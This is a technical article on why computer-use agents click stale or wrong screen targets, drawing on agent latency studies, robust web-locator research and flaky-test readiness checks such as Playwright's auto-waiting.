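# Keeping a computer-use agent's actions tied to what it saw on the screen

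## How an agent reads a screen, picks a target and clicks

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, by clicking, typing and scrolling. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as "order the same printer ink as last time", and a large AI model works out the steps. The agent needs no special connection to the programs, so the same agent can work in a web shop, a spreadsheet and a mail client. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists the success rates that developers reported for four recent models on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks. They ranged from 78.7% to 86.1%, above the human reference score of 72.4%.

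A model that is good at whole tasks can still click somewhere it didn't intend. It picks its target from a screenshot that is often several seconds old when the click arrives. In the meantime, the page may have shifted or a window may have opened over the button. In a web shop or bank account, a misplaced click can spend money, and the shop or bank usually cannot tell it from a click the user wanted.

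### The cycle

An agent repeats one cycle until it finishes the task or gives up. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) divides the cycle into perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback. In Agent S2, an open-source agent from 2025, the cycle starts when the harness, the ordinary program around the model, captures a screenshot. A large model receives the screenshot, the user's goal and the history of earlier steps, and writes a plan for the next step, such as "click the Save button". A smaller model then grounds the plan, which means it turns those words into a particular place or element on the screen. In Agent S2 the result is a pair of pixel coordinates. The harness sends a mouse click to that point and captures a new screenshot, which the large model uses to judge whether the click had the intended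 result. Other agents follow the same steps but use a single model for planning and grounding.

The harness has to wait before taking the next screenshot, because an application needs time to draw the result of a click. The standard OSWorld software waits two seconds after each action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns the screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 99.0 seconds per task with it instead of 89.5. In one run, the model opened a Save As dialog, received a screenshot without the dialog, and had to request another 5.8 seconds later.

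### What an agent observes and how it acts

A screenshot contains the pixels a person would see, but doesn't list the controls. A browser can also supply the DOM, its internal tree of a page's elements with their text and attributes. Operating systems and browsers also build an accessibility tree for screen readers, which lists controls with their roles and names. Many agents combine these sources. In the Set-of-Marks method, for instance, the harness draws an identifier on each interactive element in the screenshot, and the model answers with an identifier instead of a position.

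Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, found that generating the accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, with the longest times in applications with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite. A tree that takes 26 seconds to build may be out of date before the model reads it. The tree can also add thousands of tokens, the units of text a model reads, to every prompt.

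Actions come in two main types. A coordinate action sends a click to a pixel position, whatever is there. The browser or operating system then performs a hit test, which finds the topmost element at that point that accepts clicks, and delivers the click to it. That element may be transparent, and clicks can pass through a visible element if its programmer set it up that way. An element action specifies its target by an identifier or a path through the DOM, and automation software finds the element wherever it is. Some tools then send an ordinary mouse click to the middle of the element, so the hit test still applies. Others trigger the element's click function directly, which skips the hit test. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists agents that write scripts or call a program's functions.

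How an agent reads the screen and how it acts are separate choices, so an agent can read the DOM and still click at coordinates. The current speed comparisons mostly cover agents that use pixels for both. The desktop interface in *cua-speedrun* supplies 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshots and takes mouse clicks as pixel positions.

### Where the time goes

The observation-to-action gap is the time between the agent's last look at the screen and the moment its action takes effect. Most of that time is spent on model calls. Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 37 OSWorld tasks and found that model calls for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the total time, depending on the application. Grounding took 3% to 6%, and taking screenshots and sending input each took less than 4%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt includes the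 history of all earlier steps. Creating a user account with access to a single folder took the agent 50 steps and over 40 minutes, or roughly 48 seconds a step.

These shares are for whole tasks, and the time between a screenshot and the next click is slightly different. That time always includes planning and grounding. It includes reflection only if the agent plans its next step from the same screenshot it has just reflected on.

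Newer agents are much faster, but model calls and the processing around them still take about the same share of the time. In 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on 50 OSWorld tasks. An average task took 89.5 seconds, of which 75.7 (about 85%) went to model calls and related processing, or about 13 seconds for each request the agent sent to the desktop. Each request held about three actions on average, which the desktop carried out in order without taking a new screenshot, so the agent's view of the screen was older at the last click in a batch than at the first. When the researchers made the same model, at its highest effort setting, take a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed at 91.6% and the time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Batching therefore did not reduce accuracy, but OSWorld is a largely static benchmark, where acting on an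 old screenshot seldom causes errors.

The gap varies widely with the agent's design. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) timed Agent S3, a later agent in the same family, running on an open 27-billion-parameter model, and measured about 27 seconds of model calls per turn. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 567 milliseconds for a model that only had to press the key an on-screen prompt asked for. When the prompt vanished after half a second, the model missed it in all 42 trials. They blame the text that the model has to generate between looking and acting. Other teams measured gaps of roughly 4 to 15 seconds on desktops and phones.

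Chen and Wang also show that the length of the gap is not enough to identify what went wrong. They record four events: the screen changes, the agent receives an observation, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. In two of their runs, the gap was 400 milliseconds and the agent missed a disappearing notification. In one run, the notification vanished before the decision became final, so a fresher screenshot could have prevented the error. In the other, it vanished afterwards, while the click was on its way, and only faster delivery would have helped.

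*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.4% of steps were stale when an ordinary agent worked through 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks. The researchers inferred staleness from changes on the screen, and the figure probably overstates the danger. Their monitoring tool cut it to 8.3%, but task success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. The tool cancelled a click because of a lost target only 0.03 times per task, although it also interrupted the model's reasoning about once every two tasks. But on DynaCU-Bench, a set of web tasks with pages that change on their own, such as live dashboards, carousels and games, the target changed before 15.9% of targeted actions when the researchers switched off the check before each click, and before 3.6% with the check on.

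### The same flaw in file systems

Security engineers call this pattern time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if it had not changed. In the textbook case, from Unix, a program with administrator rights opens a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It first calls "access" to check whether that user may read the file at a given path and, if so, calls "open" on the same path. Because a path is only a name, the user can replace the file between the two calls with a link to one that only administrators may read, and the program then opens that file with its own higher rights. The Linux man-pages' *Manual of ACCESS(2) (v6.01)* advises programmers to avoid "access" for this purpose.

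One remedy is to hold a stable reference to the object. The program first opens the file and receives a handle, which stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name, then makes its checks through the handle. The Software Engineering Institute's (SEI) C coding rules include a version of this, in which the program opens the file and then confirms that it is the one it examined earlier. The other remedy is to combine the check and the use in one step. The program temporarily takes on the user's own rights and calls "open". The operating system then tests the permission and opens the file in a single operation, so the file can't be swapped between the two.

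A screen coordinate is like a file path, since what it refers to can change. A reference to an element is closer to a file handle, though how close depends on how the software finds the element again. Combining the check and the click into one step is harder. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides, and that doing so would conflict with how modern sites work. An agent can make a quick comparison just before the click, but it can't fit several seconds of model reasoning there.

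### A checkout page

Jiang and colleagues express the failure formally. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the concrete element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. A stale action goes wrong when

Bind(*a*, observed state) ≠ Bind(*a*, state at execution).

For a coordinate action, Bind is the result of the hit test at those coordinates. For an element action, it is the element the name resolves to.

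For example, a checkout page might show a total of $79. Its "Place order" button spans 860 to 1060 pixels across and 480 to 524 down, measured from the top left corner, so its centre is at (960, 502). Directly above it, an "Add express delivery" button of the same width spans 420 to 464 down. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to place the order. While the model is working, a banner loads at the top of the page and pushes everything below it down by 60 pixels.

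"Place order" now runs from 540 to 584, and "Add express delivery" from 480 to 524. A coordinate action at (960, 502) hits "Add express delivery". An element action looks up "Place order", finds its new centre at (960, 562) and clicks it there. With a 20-pixel banner, the coordinate action would also have hit "Place order", because it was aimed at the button's old centre and the button extends 22 pixels above and below its centre. Bind would then be unchanged even though the screen had changed, so acting on the old view would do no harm.

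Chen and Wang tested almost this situation. In their "Displaced Button" task, a banner appears two seconds after the page does and pushes a "Continue" button down. Clicks at the old position succeeded in 0 of 100 trials. Clicks at a position updated from a newer screenshot, without another call to the model, succeeded in all 100. The update takes about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang wrote the updating rules separately for each task, so the result does not show that a general agent could do the same on an unfamiliar page. Calling the model again is more general, but the delay can cause a click to miss when the original would have hit. When the target was a balloon drifting at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit every time, while rerunning the model took so long that every click missed.

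### Five ways to click the wrong thing

The banner is one of several things that can go wrong on this page.

| Failure | On the checkout page | Does Bind change between look and click? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding error | Nothing moves, but the model aims at (960, 442) and adds express delivery | No |
| Stale action | The banner arrives and (960, 502) now belongs to "Add express delivery" | Yes |
| Covered target | "Place order" stays where it was, but a pop-up lies over it and receives the click | Yes, if the pop-up opened after the look; no, if it was already there |
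| Altered screenshot | Someone changes the image on its way to the model, so that "Place order" appears where the real page has another button | No |
| Effect differs from label | The button reads "Place order" and also starts a monthly subscription | No |

The formal definition covers the stale action and the pop-up that opens during the gap. It leaves out the other cases because it compares the page only with itself at two moments, not with what the user wanted. Even a browser that could freeze the page would not prevent them. An altered screenshot also breaks the notation's assumption that every observation is a true product of the page. Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator and several other agents in 2025 and concluded that such agents do not verify that a button's action matches its label.

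The type of click also determines what happens when something covers the target. If a pop-up covers the "Place order" button, a tool that sends a mouse click to the middle of the button hits the pop-up, even though it found the right element. A tool that triggers the button's function directly places the order, regardless of the pop-up's message.

A changed price is harder to categorize. Suppose the banner announces a surcharge and the total rises from $79 to $94. The element action still clicks "Place order", and the user pays $15 more than the total the agent had read. Jiang and colleagues count such data changes among the vulnerabilities they study, but a click on a button does not refer to a price, so on a strict reading Bind has not changed. Su and colleagues use a broader definition that covers this case, calling an action stale if it was valid on the observed screen but is no longer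 valid on the screen where it lands. This broader definition is harder to test. Software can often determine from the page alone which element a click will reach, but judging whether the order is still valid at $94 requires knowing what the user was willing to pay.

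## Test scripts that lose their target: research on robust web locators

An element action still works after a banner appears only if the software can find the element again. Software testers have worked on that step for more than a decade. They check websites with scripts that open a page, fill in a form, click a button and read the result, and they rerun them on each new release. Every step needs a locator, a rule for finding its element. Early tools recorded screen coordinates. In *ROBULA+*, Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2016) call this method obsolete because even an imperceptible layout change can break it. Many computer-use agents have gone back to coordinates, but they take new ones from each screenshot.

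Leotta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to a website. A logical change alters what the site does, so the tester has to adjust the tests. A structural change only rearranges the page, usually to give it a new look. A person can still find a button after a structural change, but the test script may not. In *Erratum*, Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier study in which locators caused 74% of test breakages.

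### One button, three locators

Suppose the form on the checkout page contains two buttons, "Add express delivery" and then "Place order". A script could find "Place order" in any of these ways:

- **Absolute path:** `/html/body/div[1]/form/button[2]` leads from the top of the DOM to the second button in the form. The notation is XPath, a language for describing routes through the DOM.
- **Identifier:** `//*[@id="place-order"]` finds any element to which the developer gave that identifier.
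- **Visible text:** `//button[text()="Place order"]` finds a button with that label.

Each depends on a different part of the page, so different edits break them.

| Edit to the page | Absolute path | Identifier | Visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banner becomes the first `div` on the page | Finds nothing | Works | Works |
| "Add gift wrap" appears between the two buttons | Finds "Add gift wrap" | Works | Works |
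| A developer renames the identifier | Works | Finds nothing | Works |
| The label becomes "Buy now" | Works | Works | Finds nothing |
| A saved basket in the page header gets its own "Place order" button | Works | Works | Finds the saved basket's button |

The wrong match in the last row occurs because Selenium, by convention, returns the first element that fits when there are several. *A Survey on Web Testing* (Kertusha, Assres and colleagues, 2025) found that Selenium was the most widely used tool in a decade of research on web testing.

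Locators that use an element's identifier break least often. Leotta and colleagues summarize an earlier study of 2,735 locators, in which fewer than 2% of identifier locators broke from one release to the next, compared with about 12% of link text locators, 18% of "name" attribute locators and 58% of XPath locators. A browser add-on had generated most of the XPath locators. But many elements have no identifier. In *Robust web element identification for evolving applications by considering visual overlaps*, Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2023) examined the home pages of popular websites and found that developers seldom use identifiers.

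### Building a path that lasts

ROBULA+ is an algorithm that writes an XPath locator for a given element. It tries to keep the path short, on the theory that a short path depends on less of the page. It starts with a queue that holds only `//*`, which matches every element, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the first path from the queue.
2. Make narrower versions of it, in this order: specify the tag, add the identifier, add the text, add one other attribute, add a set of attributes, add the element's position among its siblings, add a level above.
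3. Return the first version that matches the target and nothing else.
4. If there is none, put the new versions at the back of the queue.

On the checkout page, `//button` fails because it matches two elements. The next version, `//*[@id="place-order"]`, matches one, so the algorithm stops. If the button had no identifier, the algorithm would have tried its text next.

The order reflects the researchers' experience of which properties last. Positions come late because they depend on the page's structure. Among attributes, the algorithm tries names and classes early and ignores link addresses, sizes, inline styles and embedded JavaScript because these often change between releases. The search can grow exponentially in the worst case, but it always ends, falling back on an absolute path if necessary. On more than a thousand elements from eight open-source applications, ROBULA+ reduced breakage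 by 90% on average compared with absolute paths, and by 63% compared with Selenium's recording tool. *Sidereal* (Leotta, Ricca and Tonella, 2021) later replaced the fixed preferences with statistics. On 611 locators from six applications, its locators broke 55% less often than ROBULA+'s.

A path of this kind still fails if the one property it relies on changes. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015), in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*, therefore let five locators vote, including an early version of ROBULA+. Each locator that matches exactly one element on the new page votes for it with a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that the locator is right. The score of an element *e* is

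*v*(*e*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *w*),

where the product runs over the locators that chose *e*. The element with the highest score wins.

Their example is a table with a phone number in the third row. A new release inserts a row for gender above it. Three of the five locators count rows, so they now point to the gender field, while the two that match the number itself still find it. If every weight is 0.5, the gender field scores 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and the phone number scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the vote picks the wrong field. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 for the row-counting locators and 0.9 for each of the other two, the phone number wins by 0.99 to 0.9625.

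The formula treats the locators as if they failed independently, but here a single edit changed three votes at once. Similarly, an agent that checks its target in several ways would gain little from extra checks if they all depend on the same part of the page.

The researchers tested the vote on 675 elements from six open-source applications, with two releases of each. Absolute paths failed for 67% of the elements, ROBULA+ for 12% and the weighted vote for 8%. An ideal vote, which picks the right element whenever at least one locator finds it, would have failed for 7%. The extra searches made the tests at most 3.8% slower.

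After each vote, the method also rewrites the locators that disagreed with the result, to prepare them for the next release. It made 914 repairs, of which 848 were correct. The other 66 tied a locator to the wrong element, an error that would carry over into later tests.

### Scoring every element on the page

Voting wastes information, because a locator that matches three elements has no vote even if one of the three is the target. Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, introduced Similo, which compares the remembered target with every visible element on the new page. It uses 14 properties. For each property *i*, a function returns a similarity between 0 and 1, and the total for a candidate *c* is

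*S*(*c*) = Σ *wᵢ* · simᵢ(target, *c*).

Similo gives a weight of 1.5 to the tag, name, identifier, visible text and neighbouring text, and 0.5 to the other properties, such as location, size and path. It returns the candidate with the highest total.

An example with three properties shows how this works. Suppose a script remembers the "Place order" button. On the new page, the label has become "Place your order", and the same 60-pixel banner as before has put "Add express delivery" exactly where "Place order" used to be. As in Similo, the location score is 1 for the same position and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 100 pixels. Similo bases the label score on the number of changed letters, but this example uses the share of words in common to keep the arithmetic simple.

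| Property | Weight | "Place your order" | "Add express delivery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Label | 1.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Location | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **2.7** | **2.0** |

The correct button scores highest. If the shop removes it, perhaps because an item has sold out, "Add express delivery" still scores 2.0, which is now the highest total on the page, so the script clicks it.

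A minimum score of 2.5 would prevent that click. But if the shop had kept the button and renamed it "Buy now", the button would score 1.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.7, and the minimum would reject the right button. Lowering the minimum wouldn't help, because "Add express delivery" scores higher than the renamed button.

Nass and colleagues describe the same weakness. Without a minimum score, Similo returns an element even when the target has not loaded yet. They suggest setting a minimum and searching again when no element reaches it, but add that a suitable value is hard to choose. (Readiness checks, which the next section covers, deal with late loading in another way.)

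The Similo evaluation used 598 elements on the home pages of 40 of the most visited websites in the United States. The Internet Archive supplied an old and a new version of each page, 12 to 60 months apart. Similo failed to locate 72 elements (12%), compared with 146 (24%) for the ideal vote, 35% for ROBULA+ and 79% for absolute paths. A search took three milliseconds on average. ROBULA+ had failed for only 12% of elements in the voting study, so these rates depend heavily on the pages and are not comparable across studies.

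The 12% counts both finding nothing and finding the wrong element as failures. All 72 of Similo's failures must have been wrong elements, because the researchers chose only elements present in both versions and Similo, as tested, always returned its best match. The ideal vote's 146 failures include an unknown number where the locators found nothing, so although Similo halved the failures, these figures do not show that it would halve the wrong clicks.

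One failure occurred on the shopping site AliExpress, where the menu link "Home & Garden" had been replaced by "Home". In a simplified calculation with four equally weighted properties, the wrong link, "Home Improvement", scored 3.21 out of 4 and the correct one scored 3.12. A minimum score would have prevented the wrong click only if it were high enough to reject both links. Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up would also have prevented it, but the researchers did not test such a rule.

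Some of the 72 "wrong" elements may have been harmless. What looks like one button is often several nested elements, such as a link containing two pieces of text, and a method can select an inner element when the answer key lists the outer one. The 2023 extension by Nass and colleagues groups elements that cover nearly the same area and treats them as one. The area two elements share, divided by the total area they cover together, must exceed 0.85, and the centre of one must lie inside the other. The extension then compares every value in the target's group with every value in the candidate's group and keeps the best match for each property.

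Accuracy rose from about 82% to 94%. However, the test favoured the extension, because the researchers picked 442 matching pairs by hand and then used the same overlap rule to expand them to 1,163.

The overlap rule makes sense for a tool that sends an ordinary mouse click, because a click in the middle of any of the nested elements lands on the same spot. It is less safe for a tool that triggers an element's click function directly, since only one of the nested elements may have that function. The rule also compares only rectangles, so an unrelated element that exactly covers a button could count as part of it.

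### Matching whole pages

The methods so far look for one element at a time. Erratum, the repair tool by Brisset and colleagues, matches all the elements of the old page with those of the new one. It first compares the tags and attributes of each pair, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It then adjusts the scores by context, so that two links, for example, score higher as a pair if their parents resemble each other. Finally, it searches for the set of pairs with the highest total score, allowing each old element at most one partner.

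That last condition matters when the target is no longer on the page. On the checkout page, the new "Add express delivery" button would normally match the old one, leaving "Place order" without a match, so the method can report that it found nothing. The method needs a full copy of the old page, which an agent that reads the DOM already has from a few seconds earlier.

By default, Erratum ignores the text inside elements, so rewording a page does not affect its accuracy. This is convenient for testers but a drawback for agents, because if a button changed from "Save draft" to "Send" and kept its place and attributes, Erratum would probably still match it. Nass and colleagues accept a similar trade-off in Similo, which tolerates changes to an element and so makes tests less likely to detect faulty ones.

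### Finding nothing or finding the wrong element

A script stops with an error if a locator finds nothing, but if the locator finds the wrong element, the script carries on and may fail several steps later, or not at all. Brisset and colleagues write that finding nothing is always preferable because it alerts the developer, but they were thinking of the time it takes to trace a fault. For an agent in a web shop or a mailbox, the wrong element may be a button that buys or deletes something, and rerunning the script does not undo the purchase or deletion.

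Only some studies report the two outcomes separately. In the table, WATER is an older repair tool that compares the target with each element of the same type. Brisset and colleagues rebuilt that part for comparison.

| Method and test | Elements | Correct | Found nothing | Wrong element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, two releases of six applications | 675 | 91.9% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Erratum, pages with random artificial changes | 49,305 | 87.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
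| WATER, same pages | 49,305 | 42.1% | 3.5% | 54.4% |
| Erratum, archived pages | 34,421 | 78.3% | 12.8% | 8.9% |
| WATER, same pages | 34,421 | 51.9% | 12.8% | 35.3% |

The figures for archived pages are estimates. Experts labelled a sample of 366 cases in which the two tools disagreed, and the researchers assumed that both tools were right whenever they agreed. In most of the cases where Erratum found no match, the experts could not find one either, so returning nothing was correct, although the table does not count these cases as correct.

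An overall error rate doesn't show how often a tool chooses the wrong element rather than finding none. On the artificially changed pages, WATER failed to find any element about as rarely as Erratum did, but it chose the wrong element six times as often. A tester who compared only how often each tool found no element would think they were equally good.

The 2023 study by Nass and colleagues gives the best indication of the drawbacks of requiring a minimum score. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, then tested Similo and its extension on the 1,163 matching pairs and an equal number of non-matching pairs.

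| Minimum score | Similo: wrong matches among those accepted | Similo: true targets missed | Extension: wrong matches among those accepted | Extension: true targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31.2% | 3.5% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.40 | 10.8% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.5% |

With the extension, cutting the share of wrong matches from 3% to almost none raises the share of true targets missed from 8% to over half. Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the non-matching pairs at random, and two random elements on a page usually have little in common. When a target disappears, a method that returns the best match picks the most similar of the hundreds of elements that remain. That element will score much higher than a random one, so more wrong matches would pass the minimum score.

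A missed target causes less trouble for an agent than for a test suite, where someone has to investigate the failure. The agent can take a new screenshot and ask the model again, which takes another model call. An agent that did this for every other click would be very slow. It would make more sense to vary the minimum with the action, setting it low for opening a menu and high for paying or deleting. Nass and colleagues likewise advise testers to set it according to how serious each kind of error is for them.

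The error rates do not apply directly to agents. Test researchers compare pages that are months or years apart, while an agent's page is usually seconds old. Most of its elements will keep their identifiers, labels and paths, so an agent should see fewer broken locators. But elements often disappear within seconds, when a notification closes or an item sells out, and most of these studies excluded such cases by selecting only elements that exist in both versions. The exception is Erratum, which Brisset and colleagues tested on clickable elements picked at random from the old page, whether or not they still existed on the new one.

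A good locator helps with stale actions, but not with grounding errors or misleading labels. If the model chose "Add express delivery" by mistake, the locator will still reliably find that element.

Website owners could make the problem easier through page design, which De Luca (2024) lists as a third type of remedy, alongside more robust tests and automatic repair. A company that tests its own site can ask its developers for stable identifiers, but an agent has to work with whatever the site provides.

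### Breaks that can be rerun

Most of the methods above date from before 2024, and their developers tested them on Selenium scripts or saved pages. Many projects now use newer tools such as Cypress and Playwright, which can also find an element by its role or visible text, much as an agent does when it reads the accessibility tree. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) collects locator breaks from projects that use these two tools, in a form that other researchers can reproduce.

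The researchers searched the history of 359 open-source projects for edits that replaced one locator with another, and found 9,572 in 211 of the projects. A developer may replace a locator that still works, so the researchers checked which edits followed a real break. They ran the test on the updated application with the new locator. If the test passed, they put the old locator back and ran the test again. A failure meant that the old locator had broken, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

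This required a working copy of each application at many points in its history. The researchers tried the ten projects with the most locator changes and succeeded with four. Those four contained 1,278 changes, and the researchers could check 580 of them. The old locator had broken in 449 cases and still worked in 131, so about a quarter of the updates were unnecessary. One project, a data-table component called angular-slickgrid, accounted for 258 of the 449 breaks, so a repair method could do well on the dataset by working well on that project.

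Each break comes with a script that can run the test with the corrected locator, restore the old locator to reproduce the failure, or run the test with a locator the user supplies. The third option allows a direct comparison of repair methods, including Similo, on applications that respond to clicks, which the archived pages in the earlier studies could not do reliably.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also propose using the dataset to evaluate both tests written in plain language, such as "press the Place order button", and AI agents that repair locators. They report no results for either, and for plain-language tests they point only to a smaller 2022 study that used Selenium. Results for plain-language tests would be directly relevant to computer-use agents, because such a test has to find its element from a description each time it runs, as an agent does.

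ReproBreak would not show how often such a method clicks the wrong element, though, because it counts a break only when the test fails, and a failed test doesn't show whether the locator found nothing or found the wrong element. If an old locator reached the wrong element and the test passed anyway, the case is among the 131 that "still worked". A language model's repair could pass in the same way. To measure wrong clicks, researchers would have to record which element each locator reached and compare it with the one the developer meant.

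## Tests that click too early: flaky interface tests and readiness checks

A locator can find the right button before the button is ready for a click. The page may still be drawing it, moving it or covering it with a loading screen. A test script that clicks too early may pass on one run and fail on the next, although nobody has changed the code. Testers call such a test flaky. Developers waste time investigating each failure only to learn that the application works. Flaky tests have also produced a long record of mistimed clicks, and some browser agents now use the checks that toolmakers built to prevent them.

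### Where the timing goes wrong

Romano, Song and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, collected 235 flaky interface tests from 62 web and Android projects. For the web, they searched the descriptions of 2.6 million code changes for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", which left 3,516 changes to read by hand. For Android, they searched closed bug reports. They worked out what made each test flaky from the developers' explanations and the fix.

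Faulty waiting was the most common cause, at 45%. These tests acted on something that had not finished loading, appearing or moving.

| What the test failed to wait for | Web | Android | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data or images from the network | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| An element to finish rendering | 47 | 14 | 61 |
| An animation | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| **All faulty waiting** | **79 of 152 (52%)** | **27 of 83 (33%)** | **106 of 235 (45%)** |

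In a network example, a test for the influxdb database created a label and tried to edit it before the server had stored it. In a rendering example, a test for generator-jhipster, a web development tool, waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it. The click sometimes failed because the grey shade behind a confirmation dialog still covered the button. This is the same problem as the covered target on the checkout page, and it occurred in an ordinary application with no attacker.

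The 45% is a share of the flaky tests that developers noticed and wrote about, so it doesn't show how often a click comes too early.

Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, found a much lower share. Of the 358 code changes from popular JavaScript projects whose cause they could identify, 70 (20%) concerned faulty waiting. They studied tests of every kind, including many that involve no screen. Of the 735 changes their search first returned, 467 came from Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. They also used separate categories for network faults, interface faults and other concurrency problems, some of which Romano and colleagues would probably have counted as faulty waiting. Both differences lower the figure, but the published counts don't show which has the larger effect. The study of interface tests is the closer comparison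 for an agent that works through a screen.

### A button that exists but isn't ready

*The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (Medeiros, Silva and Miranda, 2026) describes a typical case from Firefox for iOS. The test opens the browser's share menu, waits for the "Send to Device" button, taps it once and checks that the next screen appears. The waiting function returns as soon as the button exists in the app's internal list of elements. The menu may still be sliding into place at that moment, and iOS sometimes drops a tap during the animation and reports no error. The test then fails because the next screen never opens, though the same tap works on a slightly slower run.

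The developer replaced the single tap with a loop that taps the button, checks whether it has disappeared, and taps again if it hasn't, up to a fixed number of attempts. The repaired test no longer depends on how long the animation takes, but the developer must know what a successful tap looks like, and a second tap must do no harm.

The case is one of 91 flaky tests that Medeiros and colleagues collected from Swift projects to see whether the words in a test's code could predict flakiness. Timing-related words, such as "wait" and "timeout", were among the most informative predictors.

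### Sleeping, waiting and rerunning

The simplest repair is a fixed sleep, which pauses the script for a set time before the next step. The pause wastes time if the page is fast, and the test still fails if the page is slower than expected. Developers of the web framework Next.js raised one pause from 3 seconds to 10 because the test failed when the test servers were busy. Romano and colleagues point out that this lowers the chance of failure without removing its cause.

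Waiting for a condition is usually better. The script continues as soon as a particular element appears or disappears, and gives up after a time limit. The hard part is choosing the right condition. The generator-jhipster test waited for a button to be displayed, which was the wrong condition because a displayed button can still be covered.

Developers often choose the longer pause anyway. In *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing*, Pei, Sohn and colleagues (2023) reproduced 49 web tests with faulty waiting. Developers had repaired 31 of them by adding or lengthening a waiting time, and 18 by making the test wait for an element. Of the 34 tests that had failed at a step involving a page element, 16 still got a longer wait. Pei and colleagues suspect that it is often hard to tell which element to wait for. They built a tool that picks a waiting time from similar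 code and the project's history. With its repairs, the tests took 11% less time to run on average than with the developers' repairs.

When an agent pauses also matters. Pausing before the screenshot gives the page time to settle, so the model sees a more reliable view, but pausing between the screenshot and the click lengthens the observation-to-action gap and gives the page more time to change.

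Rerunning a test can reveal that it is flaky but doesn't fix it. A test that fails one run in ten on average has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row (0.9⁵). Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier research in which five reruns exposed about 88% of flaky tests. They also cite a report that Google used between 2% and 16% of its testing capacity to rerun flaky tests.

### Playwright's checks before a click

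The testing tool Playwright builds the second approach into its click command, so the tester doesn't have to choose a condition each time. Its documentation page *Auto-waiting* lists five conditions that must hold before a click. Playwright keeps checking until all five hold, and reports an error if the time limit runs out first. In the table, an element's "box" is the rectangle that surrounds it.

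| Check | Definition | What it catches on the checkout page | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match | The locator finds exactly one element | Stale action: "Place order" has gone, or a saved basket has added a second one | A single match that is the wrong element |
| Visible | The box is not empty and the style is not `visibility:hidden` | Stale action: the shop has hidden the button since the agent looked | A fully transparent button, which counts as visible |
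| Stable | The box has stayed the same for at least two consecutive animation frames | Stale action: the button is sliding down as the banner opens | A button that pauses and then moves again |
| Receives events | The element is the hit target at the point of the click | Covered target: a pop-up lies over the button | A picture over the button that lets clicks pass through |
| Enabled | The element is not a `button`, `select`, `input` or `textarea` with a `disabled` property | Stale action: the shop has switched the button off | A link that only looks switched off |

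The first check would have stopped Selenium's click on the saved basket's "Place order" button in the previous section, because two buttons matched.

The stability check only requires a button to stay still between two frames, which are about 17 milliseconds apart on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second. This is enough to make sure that the position Playwright calculates is still correct when the click arrives. The check would have prevented the lost tap in Firefox only if the menu had kept moving throughout its animation.

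The fourth check is the most useful against covered targets. It performs the hit test before the click and compares the result with the intended element, so it finds both visible and invisible overlays. It would have detected the shade over the generator-jhipster button.

According to Playwright's *Release notes*, version 1.65 has since added a check that makes a click wait while the element is "inert", a setting that pages use to switch off everything behind an open dialog.

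None of the checks helps with the other three failures. If the model makes a grounding error and chooses "Add express delivery", that button is unique, visible, still, uncovered and enabled, so Playwright clicks it. Playwright would also click it if someone had altered the screenshot to make the model choose it, and would click "Place order" even if that button also started a subscription. The checks also miss a total that rises from $79 to $94, because the change doesn't affect the button. Nor do they cover how the application interprets a click. Romano and colleagues describe a test of the FirefoxLite browser in which a tap reached the right shortcut, but the app registered it as a long press and opened a "Remove" menu instead of the website.

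Waiting for readiness can even cause a stale action. Suppose the shop disables "Place order" while it recalculates the total, then enables it again at $94. An immediate click during the recalculation would do nothing, but Playwright waits until the button is enabled and then places the order at a price the model has never seen. Playwright's documentation presents similar behavior as an advantage. In its example, a page disables the "Sign Up" button while the server checks a user name, then replaces it with a new, enabled button, which Playwright clicks.

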